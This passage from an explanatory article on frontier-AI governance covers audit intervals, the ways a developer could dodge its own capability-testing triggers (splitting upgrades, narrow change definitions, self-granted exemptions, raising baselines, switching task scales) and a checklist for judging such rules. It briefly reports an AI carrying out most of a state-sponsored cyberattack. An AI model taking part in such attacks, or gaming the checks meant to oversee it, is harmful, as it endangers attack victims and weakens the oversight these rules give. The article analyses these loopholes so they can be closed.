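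Gomez and colleagues accept a yearly audit as the baseline but doubt that its findings will stay relevant for a year. They cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. Misuse can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

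They therefore recommend different intervals for different kinds of findings. Those about a model's capabilities and safeguards go out of date fastest, while those about who makes decisions last longest.

| Type of audit | Where Gomez and colleagues would use it |
|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable controls |
| Every three or six months | The highest-risk areas, or after a serious incident |
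| Unscheduled, taking 6–8 weeks | New risks that the audit plan didn't anticipate |
| Continuous and automated | Controls such as logging and access, and some technical signals from models |

More frequent audits aren't always better. Gomez and colleagues warn of rising costs and "assurance fatigue", and point out that every audit takes time from the engineers and safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Automated audits reduce that burden, but somebody then has to check the automated system.

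Gomez and colleagues base this advice on an analogy with professional standards and don't measure how many problems each interval would catch. Their subject is also wider than capability testing, but their mix of annual reviews, faster checks on fast-moving risks and automated monitoring closely resembles a rule with a calendar backstop, triggers and a screening test.

An audit can't replace the screening test, though. If the second company had responded to the trigger on day 75 with an unscheduled audit lasting 6 to 8 weeks, the auditors would have finished between day 117 and day 131, possibly after the model crossed the threshold on day 130.

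Auditors also review their plans on a separate schedule from the audits themselves. The professional guidance that Gomez and colleagues cite recommends reviewing the risks behind an audit plan at least every quarter. An AI company could likewise review its triggers every three months to decide whether new kinds of tools or new elicitation methods belong on the event list, even if no model is due for a test.

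### How a company could avoid its own triggers

A product team that honestly believes its upgrade is harmless may choose the reading of the rule that lets it skip a full assessment and ship on time.

One way to avoid the trigger is to split an upgrade. If the trigger is 8 points, a company can release an 11-point improvement in two steps of 4 and 7 points. Comparing every version with the baseline removes the benefit of splitting within one product, but not if the company puts a fine-tuned model in one product and a better scaffold in another, and tests each separately. A customer who can combine them gets the full 11 points, so the company should test the combination.

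Another way is to define a change narrowly. If the second company counted only new weights as a change, its staff would test the fine-tune but ignore the scaffold and the larger budget, so they would measure only 4 of the 16 points. A broad definition is safer, since an unnecessary screening test takes little effort.

Exemptions for minor changes have the same weakness. METR's early draft lets a developer skip some or all of the process for a model it made through "minor modifications" to one it has already assessed, if the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly still apply. That is sensible for a compressed copy that has lost some ability, but the developer decides what counts as minor, possibly without running a test. A stricter exemption would apply only after a screening test had compared the new model with the original.

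A company could also raise the baseline by running a full assessment early. If it did this when the model reached 67, just below the trigger, a plain 8-point rule would set the next trigger at 75, the threshold itself. The fixed ceiling of 68 prevents this too.

Finally, the company could hide a gain by switching to harder tasks without rerunning the baseline on them. Scores can also shift unintentionally. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's index, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. Those 3 points represent more than two months of progress on the trend, so the company should use the same version of the scale to calculate both scores in a comparison.

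### A checklist for judging a rule

A reader can test a published rule by running an invented history through it, such as the one in which a model goes from 60 to 76 in three steps. If the rule is too vague to give a date on which someone has to act, that is already a serious fault. These questions should find most of the others:

- Which model, scaffold, tools and budget make up the baseline, and can the company still run them?
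- Does the event list include scaffolds, tools, computing budgets and better elicitation, as well as new weights?
- Do staff compare each new version with the last fully assessed one, or only with the version before it?
- Can a new baseline move the trigger above the capability threshold?
- Is the buffer larger than the biggest single gain so far, with room for test error?
- When the trigger fires, who has to do what, by when, and what can the company release in the meantime?
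- Who can decide that a change doesn't count, and can an outsider see that decision?
- What is the latest date for a full assessment, and do testers have to use current methods?
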